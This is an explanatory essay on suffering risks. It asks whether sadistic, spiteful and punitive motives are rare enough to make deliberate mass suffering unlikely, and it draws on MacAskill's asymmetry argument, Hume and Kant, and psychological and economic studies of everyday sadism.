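# Are Sadistic and Punitive Values Too Rare to Cause Astronomical Suffering?

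## What are agential suffering risks, and which motives could cause them?

*Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (Althaus and Gloor, Center on Long-Term Risk, 2016) defines a suffering risk, or s-risk, as the risk of an event that brings about suffering in cosmically significant amounts. "Significant" here means relative to the expected future suffering that we could still influence. An s-risk is agential when an agent intends the harm, for example a dictator who tortures whole populations because he wants them in pain. The philosopher William MacAskill has argued that deliberate suffering on such a scale is very unlikely because so few people value suffering for its own sake. That claim is hard to judge as long as "cruelty" covers several different motives, some rare and some nearly universal.

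S-risks differ from existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as outcomes that would annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Extinction need not involve much suffering, and a flourishing future could still contain a great deal of it. Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy individuals in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. Only about one in ten billion is unhappy, so the future keeps nearly all of its potential and no existential catastrophe has occurred. The event is still an s-risk, because it creates more than a thousand trillion miserable beings for every human now alive.

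In *A typology of s-risks*, Baumann (2018) requires an s-risk to involve suffering several orders of magnitude beyond what exists now, so he excludes factory farming. Yet farms and slaughterhouses killed about 70 billion land animals for meat in 2020, according to figures cited in DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*.

Space settlement and digital minds could raise the total that far. Settling space would open up far more resources than Earth has, and the populations living on them could be much larger than any so far. Some of those populations might consist of digital minds, which run on computers and could be even more numerous. Philosophers disagree about whether digital minds could suffer (only some theories of consciousness allow it), but biological settlers alone would be enough to make the numbers astronomical. Spending even a small share of those resources on purposes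 that involve suffering would produce an enormous amount of it.

### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of pursuing some other goal. His example is factory farming, where the cheapest way to meet the demand for meat causes animals to suffer, and he thinks future technology might allow something similar on a much larger scale. The people running such a system either do not care about the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but will not make the sacrifices needed to prevent it.

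Natural s-risks involve no powerful agent. For example, wild animals suffer from hunger, disease and predation, and this might be happening on many planets. If humans brought wildlife to those planets, the same suffering would count as an incidental s-risk. Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, partly because nobody has observed life beyond Earth.

Agential s-risks are those in which someone intends harm. Baumann lists sadism, hatred between groups and vengeance as possible sources, and adds that these reinforce one another in wartime. He also includes threats, where one side in a conflict says it will do something terrible unless the other yields. Threats matter for the argument about rarity because a person who tortures hostages to win a war intends their suffering but may take no satisfaction in it, so a count of the people who value suffering would leave him out.

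Baumann presents all his scenarios as informed guesses. He points out that no medieval scholar could have foreseen the atomic bomb, and that s-risks nobody has thought of yet may outweigh the ones he lists.

### A ruler and a prisoner

If a ruler has complete power over a prisoner who is in agony, an observer can't tell from the agony alone what the ruler wants. The observer could learn a good deal by finding out what would make the ruler stop.

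The ruler may be indifferent. The cell is freezing because fuel costs money, and he has never thought about it. If heating became free, or if someone else offered to pay, he would let the prisoner be warm. Psychological research suggests that this indifference is distinct from cruelty, rather than a mild form of it. Siamro and Jordan (2025), in *Disentangling Counter‐Empathy*, argue that low scores on empathy questionnaires seem to reflect apathy, and that enjoying other people's misery is a separate disposition. In the research they review, a lack of empathy is a surprisingly weak predictor of aggression.

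A ruler who uses cruelty as a means wants something from it, such as a confession, fear among the prisoner's friends, or leverage over a rival who cares about the prisoner. He stops when he gets it, or sooner if a bribe would work better. A ruler who makes threats would usually rather not carry them out. DiGiovanni notes that when a conflict ends in this kind of deliberate harm, every party is worse off, including the one who made the threat. But he may still carry out the threat if bargaining fails.

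Foulkes (2019), in *Sadism*, a review of the psychological research, treats sadism as the enjoyment of other people's physical or psychological suffering. A sadistic ruler can enjoy hurting an innocent prisoner as much as a guilty one, and he may stop when he gets bored or when something else pleases him more. He also has to know about the pain to enjoy it, so he gets nothing from the suffering of a prisoner he has never heard of. That seems to put some limit on how much suffering he has reason to create, though technology that let him watch more of it could raise the limit.

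An unconditional preference for suffering has no such limit. This ruler wants suffering to exist, no matter who suffers, and he need not enjoy or witness it. The prisoner's death is a loss to him. Given more resources, he would build more cells, even on planets he would never visit. Of the motives here, this one would turn astronomical resources most directly into astronomical suffering. It also appears to be the rarest. DiGiovanni says it is rare for humans to want to increase suffering indiscriminately, although he gives no figure.

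Suppose a ruler wants a prisoner to suffer because he believes the prisoner committed murder and deserves it. That is a retributive preference. Punishing the prisoner to deter others would instead be cruelty (or perhaps just policy) as a means. The retributive ruler would lose his wish if someone else were proved to have committed the murder, and he might also lose it once the prisoner had served a sentence he considers proportionate. According to psychological work reviewed in *The Moral Psychological Justification of Anger*, some avengers care more about getting a message across to the wrongdoer than about watching him suffer, so a sincere admission of guilt might satisfy a ruler like that. But when the ruler would stop depends entirely on what he thinks the crime deserves, and people have at times thought that wrongdoing deserves endless pain, as in doctrines that condemn sinners to eternal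 torment.

Spite has a different aim. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* defines a spiteful agent as one that is, at least under some conditions, intrinsically motivated to frustrate other agents' preferences. The paper is about AI systems, but its definition fits people equally well. If the prisoner longs to read, the spiteful ruler takes away his books, and if he longs to die a martyr, the ruler pardons him. The pardon causes hardly any pain, but a purely spiteful ruler doesn't mind. The ruler stops when the prisoner no longer wants anything the ruler could deny him.

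The last motive is the hatred that seeks to destroy a group. Here the prisoner matters to the ruler because he belongs to a people the ruler wants gone. Killing him quickly serves this purpose as well as killing him slowly, and the ruler is finished when nobody in the group is left. Aristotle distinguished this kind of hatred from anger in the *Rhetoric*, in the fourth century BC. He wrote that the angry man wants his victim to feel what is done to him, whereas "the hater does not mind whether they feel or not" and wants them to cease to exist. He added that time cures anger but not hatred. Modern psychologists have come to much the same view. In *Why We Hate*, Fischer, Halperin and colleagues argue that hate aims to eliminate its target, and that people hate others more for who they are than for what they have done. Landers, whose research is covered in PsyPost's *new psychology research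 shows that hatred is not just intense anger*, found that people bargain less as their hatred grows.

It follows that pure hatred leads to mass killing more readily than to lasting torment. But few people's hatred is likely to be pure, since one person can easily have both of the wishes Aristotle distinguishes. Baumann describes group hostility that spirals into a desire to harm the other side as much as possible, and a ruler with that desire would torture the prisoner before killing him.

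### Two meanings of "sadism"

Some writers on s-risks use "sadism" to cover much more than enjoyment of suffering. Buhler's *Sadism and s-risks from first principles* (2024) defines it as an intrinsic preference for more suffering in a given context, meaning that the person wants the suffering for its own sake. The context can be anything, including a belief that the victim deserves it, so the definition covers people who want wrongdoers to suffer and people who want members of a hostile tribe to suffer. A ruler who orders a murderer's torture, thinks it fair and takes no pleasure in it is a sadist in Buhler's sense but not in Foulkes's.

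Buhler cares about what people might do with great power, and for that purpose it matters little whether someone who wants suffering also enjoys it. Foulkes wants a trait that psychologists can measure. Some psychologists also count a desire for power over the victim as sadism, but she doesn't, for three reasons. Every definition mentions pleasure, while only some mention power. Research on how sadism relates to the other dark traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy) treats enjoyment of cruelty as sadism's defining feature. And someone who hurts others to feel powerful may well be enjoying the power. But if the pleasure comes from the power, a ruler who could dominate a prisoner without hurting him might be just as content, and it is then doubtful that he values suffering at all.

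Buhler also distinguishes sadism in the wide sense from spite. The sadist cares about what the victim feels, while the spiteful agent wants to frustrate the victim's preferences, whether or not the victim feels it. Buhler compares this to the difference between hedonistic utilitarianism, which counts experiences, and preference utilitarianism, which counts satisfied preferences. In practice the two motives usually occur together, because people who thwart others mostly want to see them upset. Buhler calls this combination "spiteful sadism". Someone might be sadistic without being spiteful if they happily hurt a consenting partner, or have no interest in tormenting something they believe has preferences but no feelings. The distinction also matters in practice because a readiness to retaliate can protect people from bullies, so one might want to reduce sadism but leave some spite in place.

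The table applies the three definitions to the ruler, according to what he wants.

| What the ruler wants | Sadism as enjoyment (Foulkes's sense) | Sadism as any intrinsic wish for suffering (Buhler's sense) | Spite |
|---|---|---|---|
| To enjoy the prisoner's pain | Yes | Yes | Only if he also wants to thwart him |
| Suffering as such, whoever undergoes it | Only if he enjoys it | Yes | Only if he also wants to thwart them |
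| Suffering for the guilty | Only if he enjoys it | Yes | Yes |
| To thwart the prisoner's wishes | Only if he enjoys the distress | Only if he wants the distress too | Yes |
| The end of the prisoner's people | Only if he enjoys their pain | Only if he wants them to suffer first | Yes, towards a group |
| A confession | No | No | No |
| A cheap prison | No | No | No |

The number of people who count as sadists depends heavily on whether the definition includes wanting the guilty to suffer. Under the narrow definition, sadists are a minority. In *Sadism and Personality Disorders*, Lobbestael, Slaoui and Gollwitzer (2023) put the share of students who report sadism below the clinical level at around 7%, and they suspect the true share is higher because people dislike admitting to it. The wide definition adds everyone who wants wrongdoers to suffer for its own sake, which could be most of humanity.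 Macé and colleagues describe a preference for punishing at least some kinds of perceived wrongdoing as ubiquitous in humans, but they judge a general wish to impose large costs on others unconditionally to be rare. Some people who want punishment are after deterrence or an apology rather than suffering as an end, so sadism in Buhler's sense must be less than ubiquitous, though its share could still be many times 7%.

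Even under the narrow definition, a researcher who counts enjoying misfortune as sadism would find much more of it than one who counts only making misery worse. Siamro and Jordan asked people to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Statements about enjoying misfortunes that others had not caused, such as the pleasure of watching "fail" videos, averaged between 2.3 and 3.1 across five samples. Statements about actively making someone's misery worse, such as liking to kick people when they are down, averaged between 1.3 and 1.4.

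Some questionnaires also measure things that are not sadism under any definition. Foulkes objects to an item in the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, a common measure, that reads "Sometimes I get so angry I want to hurt people". She argues that agreeing with it reflects provocation and poor temper control more than pleasure in pain.

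## Why would the rarity of cruel values make deliberate mass suffering unlikely?

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill argues that some people do good things because they think them good, while hardly anyone does bad things because they are bad. He therefore finds it easier to believe that people will set out to build the best world they can than that they will set out to build the worst. He made the same case in an August 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers.

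In *What We Owe the Future*, William MacAskill compares the best possible future, which he calls eutopia, with the worst, which he calls anti-eutopia. Nobody can survey every possible future, so he uses these two extremes to make some progress. He thinks anti-eutopia would be worse than eutopia would be good, but so much less likely that the future looks positive on balance.

### The asymmetry of motives

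In the interview, host Rob Wiblin asked whether we should expect more good or more bad from the future. MacAskill offered some history and some theory, and called both "pretty weak as far as evidence goes". The history is inconclusive, partly because fish account for roughly 80% of all the years vertebrates have lived, and it is hard to know what a fish's life is like. The theory is the asymmetry of motives, which he described as an armchair argument but also found "very powerful".

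He compared two scenarios. In one, humanity deals with the great risks, deliberates for a long time, works out what matters and then tries to produce it, which he thought was "not so crazy". In the other, everyone gets together and decides to make the worst possible world, which he found very hard to imagine. Earlier in the conversation he had asked how many people in history were "effective anti-altruists", people who work at causing harm as carefully as some altruists work at doing good. Wiblin thought such people could coordinate only if they saved their sadism for outsiders.

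This argument doesn't assume that people are nice. MacAskill accepts that selfish people do harm as a side effect and that confused people do harm they believe is good. He also finds it very plausible that humanity will squander almost all the value it could achieve. But most ways of squandering it lead to futures with a value near zero, slightly good or slightly bad, and he thinks the futures far from zero are mostly good.

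Self-interest may make the worst outcome less likely, because almost everyone wants a good life for themselves and nobody wants to be a victim in anti-eutopia. MacAskill also expects selfish people and altruists to strike bargains. If one group wants great monuments and needs workers to build them, the altruists can ask for the workers to be happy, which would cost little in a very rich society. A population of mostly indifferent people and a few altruists could then do fairly well, unless it also had as many sadists bargaining for misery.

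### The argument as four premises

MacAskill did not set the argument out step by step. To reach the conclusion that deliberate suffering on an astronomical scale is very unlikely, it needs something like these premises:

1. Few agents want suffering for its own sake.
2. An agent's values shape the long-run future only through the power that the agent holds.
3. Agents who want suffering are no likelier than others to win great power.
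4. Nobody deliberately creates suffering on an astronomical scale unless someone powerful wants it for its own sake.

Suppose one person in a thousand wants suffering for its own sake, and people gain power at random. If a single person rules everything, the chance that he wants suffering is one in a thousand. If a hundred people rule together by majority vote, the chance that most of them want it is practically zero. But if a hundred people each get a separate part of the universe to use as they like, the chance that at least one of them wants suffering is roughly one in ten, although he would probably control only a hundredth of the total. So even when cruel values are equally rare, the way people divide power changes both the chance of a disaster and its size.

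Premise 1 depends on how many people want others to suffer for its own sake, and on how many want only wrongdoers to suffer, but without limit. The calculation above treats the hundred rulers as a random sample of humanity, which they would not be if they all belonged to a party that hated the same people. The premise therefore also depends on whether ideological hatred could make cruel values common among rulers even if individual sadism is rare. Many future agents may not be human, so it matters too whether AI systems could come to value suffering or punishment.

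The second premise, though intuitive, depends on how many people it takes to hold power. Dictators have always needed soldiers and jailers willing to carry out their orders, so a cruel ruler has reason to worry about how many people share his tastes. To test the premise, we need to ask what a cruel minority could do with AI that obeys it.

Someone could accept that cruel values are rare and still reject premise 3, because cruel or ruthless people may gain power more often than others. A trait found in one person in a thousand could turn up in one ruler in ten if the trait, or something that goes along with it, helps people gain power.

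Premise 4 is the easiest to find exceptions to, at least on a small scale. People torture others for confessions, for example, and carry out threats. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025, written partly with Fin Moorhouse) gives the example of Alice, who doesn't care about animals, and Bob, who does. Alice can threaten to mistreat a great many animals unless Bob hands over resources. If he refuses and she goes ahead, she deliberately causes suffering that neither of them values. A defender of the argument has to say that people will avoid carrying out such threats on a vast scale, perhaps because both sides lose when a threat is carried out.

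### Hume and Kant on malice

The idea that hardly anyone is purely malicious is much older than the debate about s-risks. In section V of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), David Hume says that people approve of conduct that is useful to others, even when they gain nothing from it, because they have some concern for others. He asks whether anyone out walking would tread on a stranger's gouty toes as willingly as on the pavement. "Absolute, unprovoked, disinterested malice has never perhaps place in any human breast", he writes. He suggests that even the emperor Nero was cruel out of constant fear and resentment. If Nero had simply loved cruelty, Hume argues, he would always have preferred his brutal prefect Tigellinus to his better advisers, Seneca and Burrhus.

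Hume gives a reason why malice might be rare, whereas MacAskill's question about effective anti-altruists does not. If people naturally care about others, cruelty needs some further cause, such as fear or grievance, and may fade when that cause goes away. A rich and peaceful future might then contain less cruelty.

But Hume's claim does little to show that cruelty is rare. He says "perhaps", he counts nobody, and his three adjectives exclude most of the cruelty people worry about. "Unprovoked" excludes revenge, and "disinterested" probably excludes people who hurt others because they enjoy it. In his earlier *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume treats a kind of malice as an ordinary passion, because other people's misery makes our own situation feel better by comparison. Cruelty with a motive can also do just as much harm, since Nero's fear did not make his victims suffer any less.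 MacAskill seems to see this. He told 80,000 Hours that if the Romans had been close to building powerful AI, he would be really worried about Nero or Caligula developing it, even if it stayed under human control.

Immanuel Kant makes a stronger denial in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), where he argues that human beings never do evil because it is evil. He calls a being diabolical if its motive is opposition to the moral law. In his view, people do wrong because they put their own advantage ahead of that law. A thief knows that stealing is wrong and would rather it were not, but he steals for the gain.

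But someone who tortures for pleasure also fits this description, since he puts his pleasure above his duty. Kant denies only that people rebel against morality for the sake of rebelling. In the same book he says that every human being has a propensity to evil, and he cites as evidence travellers' reports of unprovoked cruelty that benefited nobody. The reports may well have been unfair to the peoples they described, but his use of them shows that he saw no conflict between his denial and widespread gratuitous cruelty. His view would be consistent with a world where half the population enjoyed torture.

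MacAskill's wording, that very few agents pursue things "that are bad because they are bad", can be read the same way. An inquisitor who wants heretics to burn is pursuing something terrible, but he thinks it is good, so he does not pursue it because it is bad. Philosophers would say that he wants the bad *de re* (the thing he wants is in fact bad) but not *de dicto* (he does not want it under the description "bad"). MacAskill relies on this distinction in his later essays, though he applies it to people who aim at the good. Almost nobody wants the bad *de dicto*, but far more people could want it *de re*. Premise 1 is about people like the inquisitor, because they do want suffering.

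In the interview, MacAskill would presumably have put the inquisitor among the confused. He said that in a future with complete factual knowledge, nobody could look down on others because of false beliefs about their intelligence without deceiving themselves, so learning more might clear up some confusion of this sort. But he strongly rejected the idea that most moral disagreement is about facts, calling moral ideals the horse and factual beliefs the cart. If he is right, an inquisitor who knew every fact might still want the fires lit.

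The strict reading also leaves very few people on the good side of the comparison. MacAskill guessed that no one has ever come to power and then hired moral philosophers to help change their own ideology. His later essays with Moorhouse describe most people as having "a bunch of things they like, including their own power". So if the asymmetry is about rulers who seek the good or the bad as such, it compares two groups with almost no members. It is much more believable as a looser comparison between people who would like others to be happy and people who would like them to suffer. There are clearly many people of the first kind, but only evidence about actual people can settle how many there are of the second.

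### What people worried about s-risks accept

Most writers who take s-risks seriously do not dispute that extreme cruelty is unusual. Baumann hopes that sadism will be rare. Buhler thinks that astronomical harm from sadism is very unlikely by default, even if sadism is defined broadly enough to include retribution. That definition could cover a large part of humanity, so Buhler's confidence probably does not rest only on how few sadists there are. Most people who would like to see a murderer suffer have no plans to cause suffering on an astronomical scale.

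So the disagreement with MacAskill is largely about what the low probability implies. Someone can agree that deliberate astronomical suffering is very unlikely and still want to work on preventing it, because it would be so bad or because so few others are working on it. MacAskill himself writes that s-risks deserve to be taken seriously and might be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how much they think can be done about them.

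Buhler also fears that discussing sadistic s-risks could spread the ideas that make them possible. This is hard to test, but it matters for premise 1, which assumes that the number of people with cruel values will stay about as low as it is now. If reading about an idea could win people over to it, the present number would be a poor guide to a future in which the idea was better known. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly write that learning about threats can sometimes make them more likely, and that researchers are therefore reluctant to circulate their work. As a result, outsiders have less information with which to judge how large the risk is.

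### Objections from early readers

One listener found the asymmetry unpersuasive and responded to the interview with *Is the future good in expectation?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The listener accepted that people become more altruistic as they get richer and their basic needs are met, and doubted only that the rarity of sadists implies a good future. A commenter who had at first disagreed replied that people who were as selfish as today but smarter would coordinate better and benefit one another through trade. The commenter then admitted that the outcome could be bad instead if those people selfishly wanted factory-farmed meat, with the torture as a by-product, and withdrew the disagreement.

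That exchange shows that an argument about sadists can't establish that the future will be good overall, since much suffering has nothing to do with sadism. It doesn't undermine the narrower claim that deliberate mass suffering is unlikely, which is all the four premises support.

Comparing only the two extremes also leaves out outcomes that nobody intends. Evolution, for instance, produces animals that may suffer more than they enjoy. MacAskill partly answered this in the interview. He expects future populations to be mostly agents, who can plan and change their circumstances, with few "patients", who are conscious but cannot control what happens to them. Because agents want their lives to go well and can act on that, there is less reason to worry about something like wild animal suffering on a cosmic scale. But this does little to reduce the worry about cruel rulers. A prisoner can plan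 as well as anyone, but if a ruler controls his circumstances, he is a patient in MacAskill's sense. Expecting few patients therefore partly assumes that there will be few such rulers.

A more serious gap in the argument is that far more outcomes count as an s-risk than as an anti-eutopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that eutopia is such a narrow target that people would reach it only by an extraordinary coincidence if they were not aiming for it, and the same should hold for anti-eutopia. But torturing the population of a few planets would count as an s-risk, even if everyone else in the galaxy lived well. A single cruel ruler with a small share of the universe could do that without persuading the rest of humanity to join in.

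### Has MacAskill changed the argument?

In a footnote to *Better Futures*, MacAskill keeps a milder form of his 2022 conclusion. He expects people to create bad things less often than they miss opportunities to create good ones. This claim is weaker because a missed opportunity needs no motive, and it is easy to believe there will be many of them. He also suspects that work on making good futures better is generally a higher priority than work on s-risks, though he is "far from certain". He estimates that, allowing for uncertainty between moral views, bad things like suffering should count about four to ten times as much as good things like happiness. If so, cruel values would have to be rarer to be safely ignored than if the two counted equally.

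He has also become more optimistic about the future. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, one of his essays with Moorhouse, he thought in 2022 that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He now puts it at 5–10%. He raised his estimate because of arguments about how people might converge on good values or trade with one another, so the change is not new evidence that cruelty is rare.

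The essays also contain a calculation that makes small amounts of cruelty look more important. On some moral views, there is a ceiling on how much good things can add to the value of the future, and bad things are counted separately. Suppose that a happy civilisation around one star already gets at least halfway to the ceiling. Spreading it to all 10²² stars within reach can then at most double its value. If bad things count as much as good ones, a single star system full of misery would leave that larger civilisation no better than the one happy star system alone. On views without a ceiling, one star system in 10²² would hardly matter. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure which kind of view is right, so it is uncertain how rare cruel rulers would have to be for the harm they did to be negligible.

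## How many people want others to suffer for its own sake?

Psychologists have mostly studied this by asking people whether they enjoy cruelty, and occasionally by giving them a chance to be cruel in a laboratory. About 6 or 7% of students surveyed say they enjoy it. That is far more than one person in a thousand, but many of these students may have been thinking of mockery or a fist fight, and the researchers did not ask whether they would like to see a stranger tortured. In experiments, larger minorities (and in one case a majority) have harmed innocent people when they had little to lose by it, though often for reasons other than wanting them to suffer.

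### How psychologists measure sadism

Psychiatrists have no diagnosis for everyday sadism, so there is no clinical count of everyday sadists. In the 1980s the American Psychiatric Association listed "sadistic personality disorder" in an appendix to its diagnostic manual as a category that needed more study, and later dropped it. Foulkes explains in *Sadism* that people who fitted the description often had another personality disorder, and that critics feared courts would treat the label as an excuse.

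Researchers measure sadism with questionnaires. People read statements such as "Hurting people is exciting", from the Short Sadistic Impulse Scale, and say how far they agree. The Assessment of Sadistic Personality (ASP) has three groups of statements, about subjugating people, taking pleasure in cruelty and lacking empathy. Foulkes thinks the statements about empathy have more to do with psychopathy than with sadism. *A psychometric investigation of the Assessment of Sadistic Personality* (Plouffe, Smith and Saklofske, 2019) found that sadism correlates with narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. All four traits may well involve callousness, but some of the overlap could come from the wording of the statements. Someone who likes to dominate people and doesn't care how they feel could get a fairly high ASP score without wanting anyone to suffer.

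Other scales have similar problems. On one, people score as more sadistic if they disagree with "I never said mean things to my parents", though most honest adults would disagree. Another includes "I know how to hurt someone with words alone". As Foulkes points out, everyone knows how to do that, and many people who agree with the statement would never do it or enjoy it.

Sadism may also take several distinct forms. *Subclinical Sadism and the Dark Triad* (2019) describes an online study of 615 students whose answers separated into physical sadism, verbal sadism and vicarious sadism, which means enjoying cruelty that someone else commits. A student who loves cutting remarks and a student who loves violent films could therefore get the same total score, though perhaps neither wants to hurt anyone physically.

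Even on a perfectly worded scale, an average score doesn't show how many people want others to suffer. Suppose a statement averages 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the averages for Siamro and Jordan's statements about making someone's misery worse. Perhaps 30% of people chose 2 (roughly "disagree") and everyone else chose 1, in which case nobody in the sample is a sadist by any ordinary standard. But the same average would result if 5% strongly endorsed cruelty by choosing 7 and everyone else chose 1.

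Estimates of how many people are sadists depend on the cut-off score, and the choice of cut-off can matter more than the data. For example, in a study that interviewed 43,093 American adults, 6.2% met the criteria for narcissistic personality disorder when the criteria were applied one way. Only 1.0% of the same people met them under a stricter rule that every symptom had to cause distress or impairment. Sadism scales don't even have agreed criteria, and Foulkes reports that sadistic traits vary continuously, with no natural gap between sadists and everyone else.

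### What people admit to

The 7% estimate from Lobbestael and colleagues, mentioned earlier, is for students. *From Psychopaths to 'Everyday Sadists'*, in Neuroscience News, reports that about 6% of undergraduates admit getting pleasure from hurting others, and calls such people "rare, but not rare enough". Weaker impulses are more common. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology notes that ordinary people often report some degree of sadism when psychologists ask about it.

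A much larger set of answers comes from the psychologists Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler. They study the "dark factor of personality", their term for a general tendency to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, along with beliefs that justify doing so. More than 37,000 people in over 30 countries rated 16 statements for them. The table paraphrases four of the statements and gives the raw percentages for each.

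| What people said about themselves | Strongly | Less strongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| They would like to make some people suffer, even if they had to join them in hell | 6.4% | 10.3% | 16.7% |
| They would take one punch so that someone they disliked got two | 7.7% | 13.4% | 21.1% |
| Hurting people would not make them very uncomfortable | 3.6% | 8.2% | 11.8% |
| They do not find it hard to see someone suffer | 3.8% | 7.6% | 11.4% |

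One person in six says they would like to make some people suffer, even if the consequences for themselves were severe. But respondents could choose whom to think of, and many probably thought of someone who had wronged them. Someone who agrees may therefore only want revenge, and the researchers classify the statement under a trait that includes resentment, not under sadism. The result would seriously challenge the claim that cruel values are rare if people had meant strangers picked at random.

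The punch also goes to someone the respondent dislikes, and part of the appeal may be coming out ahead by taking one punch while the other person takes two. The last two rows are about callousness, and a person who isn't bothered by suffering might still see no reason to cause it.

Consistently cruel answers are also much rarer than occasional ones. More than two million people have taken versions of the test online, and about 3% of them scored at least as high as someone would by giving the darker answer to all 16 statements without ever choosing the strongest option. But the test also measures selfishness and manipulation, and people who look for a dark personality test online are not a random sample.

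The true numbers could be higher than these, because people may hide cruel wishes out of shame or deceive themselves about them. They could also be lower, because in almost any survey roughly 4% of respondents will agree with something absurd, either as a joke or because they aren't paying attention. Such answers could make up most of a 6% result but only a small part of a 50% result.

Surveys about sex find more people with sadistic wishes. Foulkes cites a sample of 367 men aged 40 to 79, of whom 21.8% had sexual fantasies about causing pain. In another sample, of 1,040 men and women, 5.5% had engaged in sadistic sexual behaviour at least once. But most of this behaviour happens between consenting partners, and early studies found that people who enjoy it usually aren't cruel outside sex. A man who likes hurting a partner who enjoys it, and stops when asked, would probably get no satisfaction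 from a prisoner's agony.

### Killing bugs and blasting strangers with noise

People can answer a questionnaire falsely, so Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013), in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*, tested behavior. They told 71 psychology students that the study was about tolerance for challenging jobs and offered them four: killing bugs, helping the experimenter kill bugs, cleaning dirty toilets, or putting up with the pain of ice water. Students who chose to kill got a modified coffee grinder that made a crunching sound and three live pill bugs in cups labelled Muffin, Ike and Tootsie. They had to drop the bugs into the grinder and force down the lid. A hidden barrier kept the bugs away from the blades, so none died.

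Nineteen students (26.8%) chose to kill bugs, and another 19 chose to help kill them. These figures don't show how many people like killing, because the researchers left out any pleasant or neutral job, expecting that most people would take it. Some of the 19 who chose killing may only have wanted to avoid cleaning toilets or enduring cold water.

In the study, students who chose killing were more sadistic on average. Each standard deviation increase in sadism score roughly doubled the odds of a more sadistic choice, after adjustment for the other dark traits, gender and fear of bugs. But the estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio from 1.09 (almost no effect) to 10.76 (a very large one). Without the adjustments for gender and fear of bugs, the result was not statistically significant (p = .10).

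The students' feelings afterwards are better evidence about motive. Among students with high sadism scores, those who had killed bugs reported more pleasure than those who had not, while low scorers showed no such difference. "High" here means one standard deviation above the average of these 71 students. In any roughly bell-shaped distribution, about one person in six scores at least that high, even if nobody in the sample is especially cruel. The students who killed bugs also may not have wanted them to suffer. They may have enjoyed the crunch or the strangeness of the task while believing that pill bugs feel nothing.

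In their second experiment, Buckels and colleagues had another 71 students each play a game against a fictitious human opponent, supposedly in the next room. Whoever pressed a button faster could blast the other with white noise, at a level from 0 to 10, for up to five seconds. The loudest blast was 90 decibels, about as loud as a lawnmower. The opponent always chose 0, so the students had no reason to retaliate.

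When students could blast an opponent with noise without doing extra work, those with higher sadism scores blasted harder, but so did those with higher psychopathy and narcissism scores. Students high in sadism also turned the noise up after learning that the opponent would not fight back, which is hard to explain as self-defence.

Other students had to earn each blast by counting letters in nonsense text. Sadism was the only trait associated with willingness to do this work in order to hurt someone. If the finding holds up, it is some of the best laboratory evidence that a few people want to hurt others for its own sake, because they did a boring task and gained nothing else from it. But it is also the weakest result in the paper. When the researchers controlled for the other dark traits and gender, it missed the usual threshold for significance (p = .08), and their statistics imply that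 this analysis included only about 27 people.

Later experiments support the general pattern without exactly replicating these two. David Chester and colleagues ran eight experiments on aggression and found that people with more sadistic traits enjoyed aggression more, and that the more they enjoyed it, the more aggressive they were. According to Foulkes, the more sadistic participants were also in a worse mood afterwards, even after accounting for their earlier mood, and nobody knows why. *Those who (enjoy to) hurt* (2024) returned to bug killing with 120 participants and looked at which dark traits go with pleasure in hurting animals and people. None of these samples can be used to estimate how many people in the world are sadists, though they could show that sadism scores predict behaviour.

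In 2021 the psychologist Stefan Pfattheicher and colleagues showed some people a dull video and others an interesting one, and gave both groups the option of putting maggots through a grinder while they watched. Nearly one in five of the bored viewers shredded at least one maggot, and almost none of the others did. Unlike Buckels and colleagues' students, these people could choose to do nothing. So perhaps a fifth of people will be cruel to a maggot for amusement when they are bored, but most of them won't when they have something better to watch. A desire that goes away so easily seems unlikely to last as a goal for the universe.

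### Burning other people's money

Economists have studied a related motive by letting people destroy each other's money. In an early experiment, published in 2001 as *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, Daniel Zizzo and Andrew Oswald had subjects gamble, gave some of them extra unearned money, and then let everyone "burn" part of what the others held. Burners paid a fraction of the money they destroyed, up to a quarter in the most expensive version. Almost two thirds of the subjects burned somebody's money, though they could not profit from it.

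Few of the burners can have been sadists in Foulkes's sense, since the victims lost some cash and the burners never saw them react. Subjects burned the money of the rich more than that of the poor, and those who had missed out on the extra money seemed to care whether the others deserved it. Envy and a sense of unfairness explain this better than cruelty does, so burning money is closer to spite than to sadism.

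A later experiment by Klaus Abbink and Abdolkarim Sadrieh, published in 2009 as *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, removed the unfairness. In their joy-of-destruction game, two players each received some money and simultaneously decided how much of the other's to destroy. In one version, chance could also destroy some of the money, so players could not tell whether their partner had caused a loss. In that version, with no fear of retaliation, players destroyed money in almost 40% of their decisions. They destroyed far less when their partners could see who had done it.

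Abbink and Benedikt Herrmann then made people pay to destroy their partner's money and let them play only once, so nobody could be taking revenge for an earlier round. In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness* (2011), they reported that about a tenth of players destroyed the money when their partner would know, and about a quarter did when chance might have been to blame. Fear of retaliation can't explain the difference, because the players never met again in either version. Many people seem willing to be nasty if nobody can be sure they did it.

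A quarter is a large minority, but malice isn't the only possible explanation for their choice. If two people start with the same amount and one loses half, the other is now ahead, and some people will pay to be ahead. Others may press the button out of boredom, because there is little else to do. Zizzo himself later wrote about how subjects guess what an experimenter expects and try to supply it, and in a game with hardly any options except destruction, they can easily guess that destruction is expected.

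Herrmann and two colleagues also ran the game with livestock herders in Namibia, and those from areas with poorer pasture destroyed more. This fits Hume's view of cruelty, but reducing hardship would not necessarily reduce the number of people who enjoy harming others.

### Punishing people for cooperating

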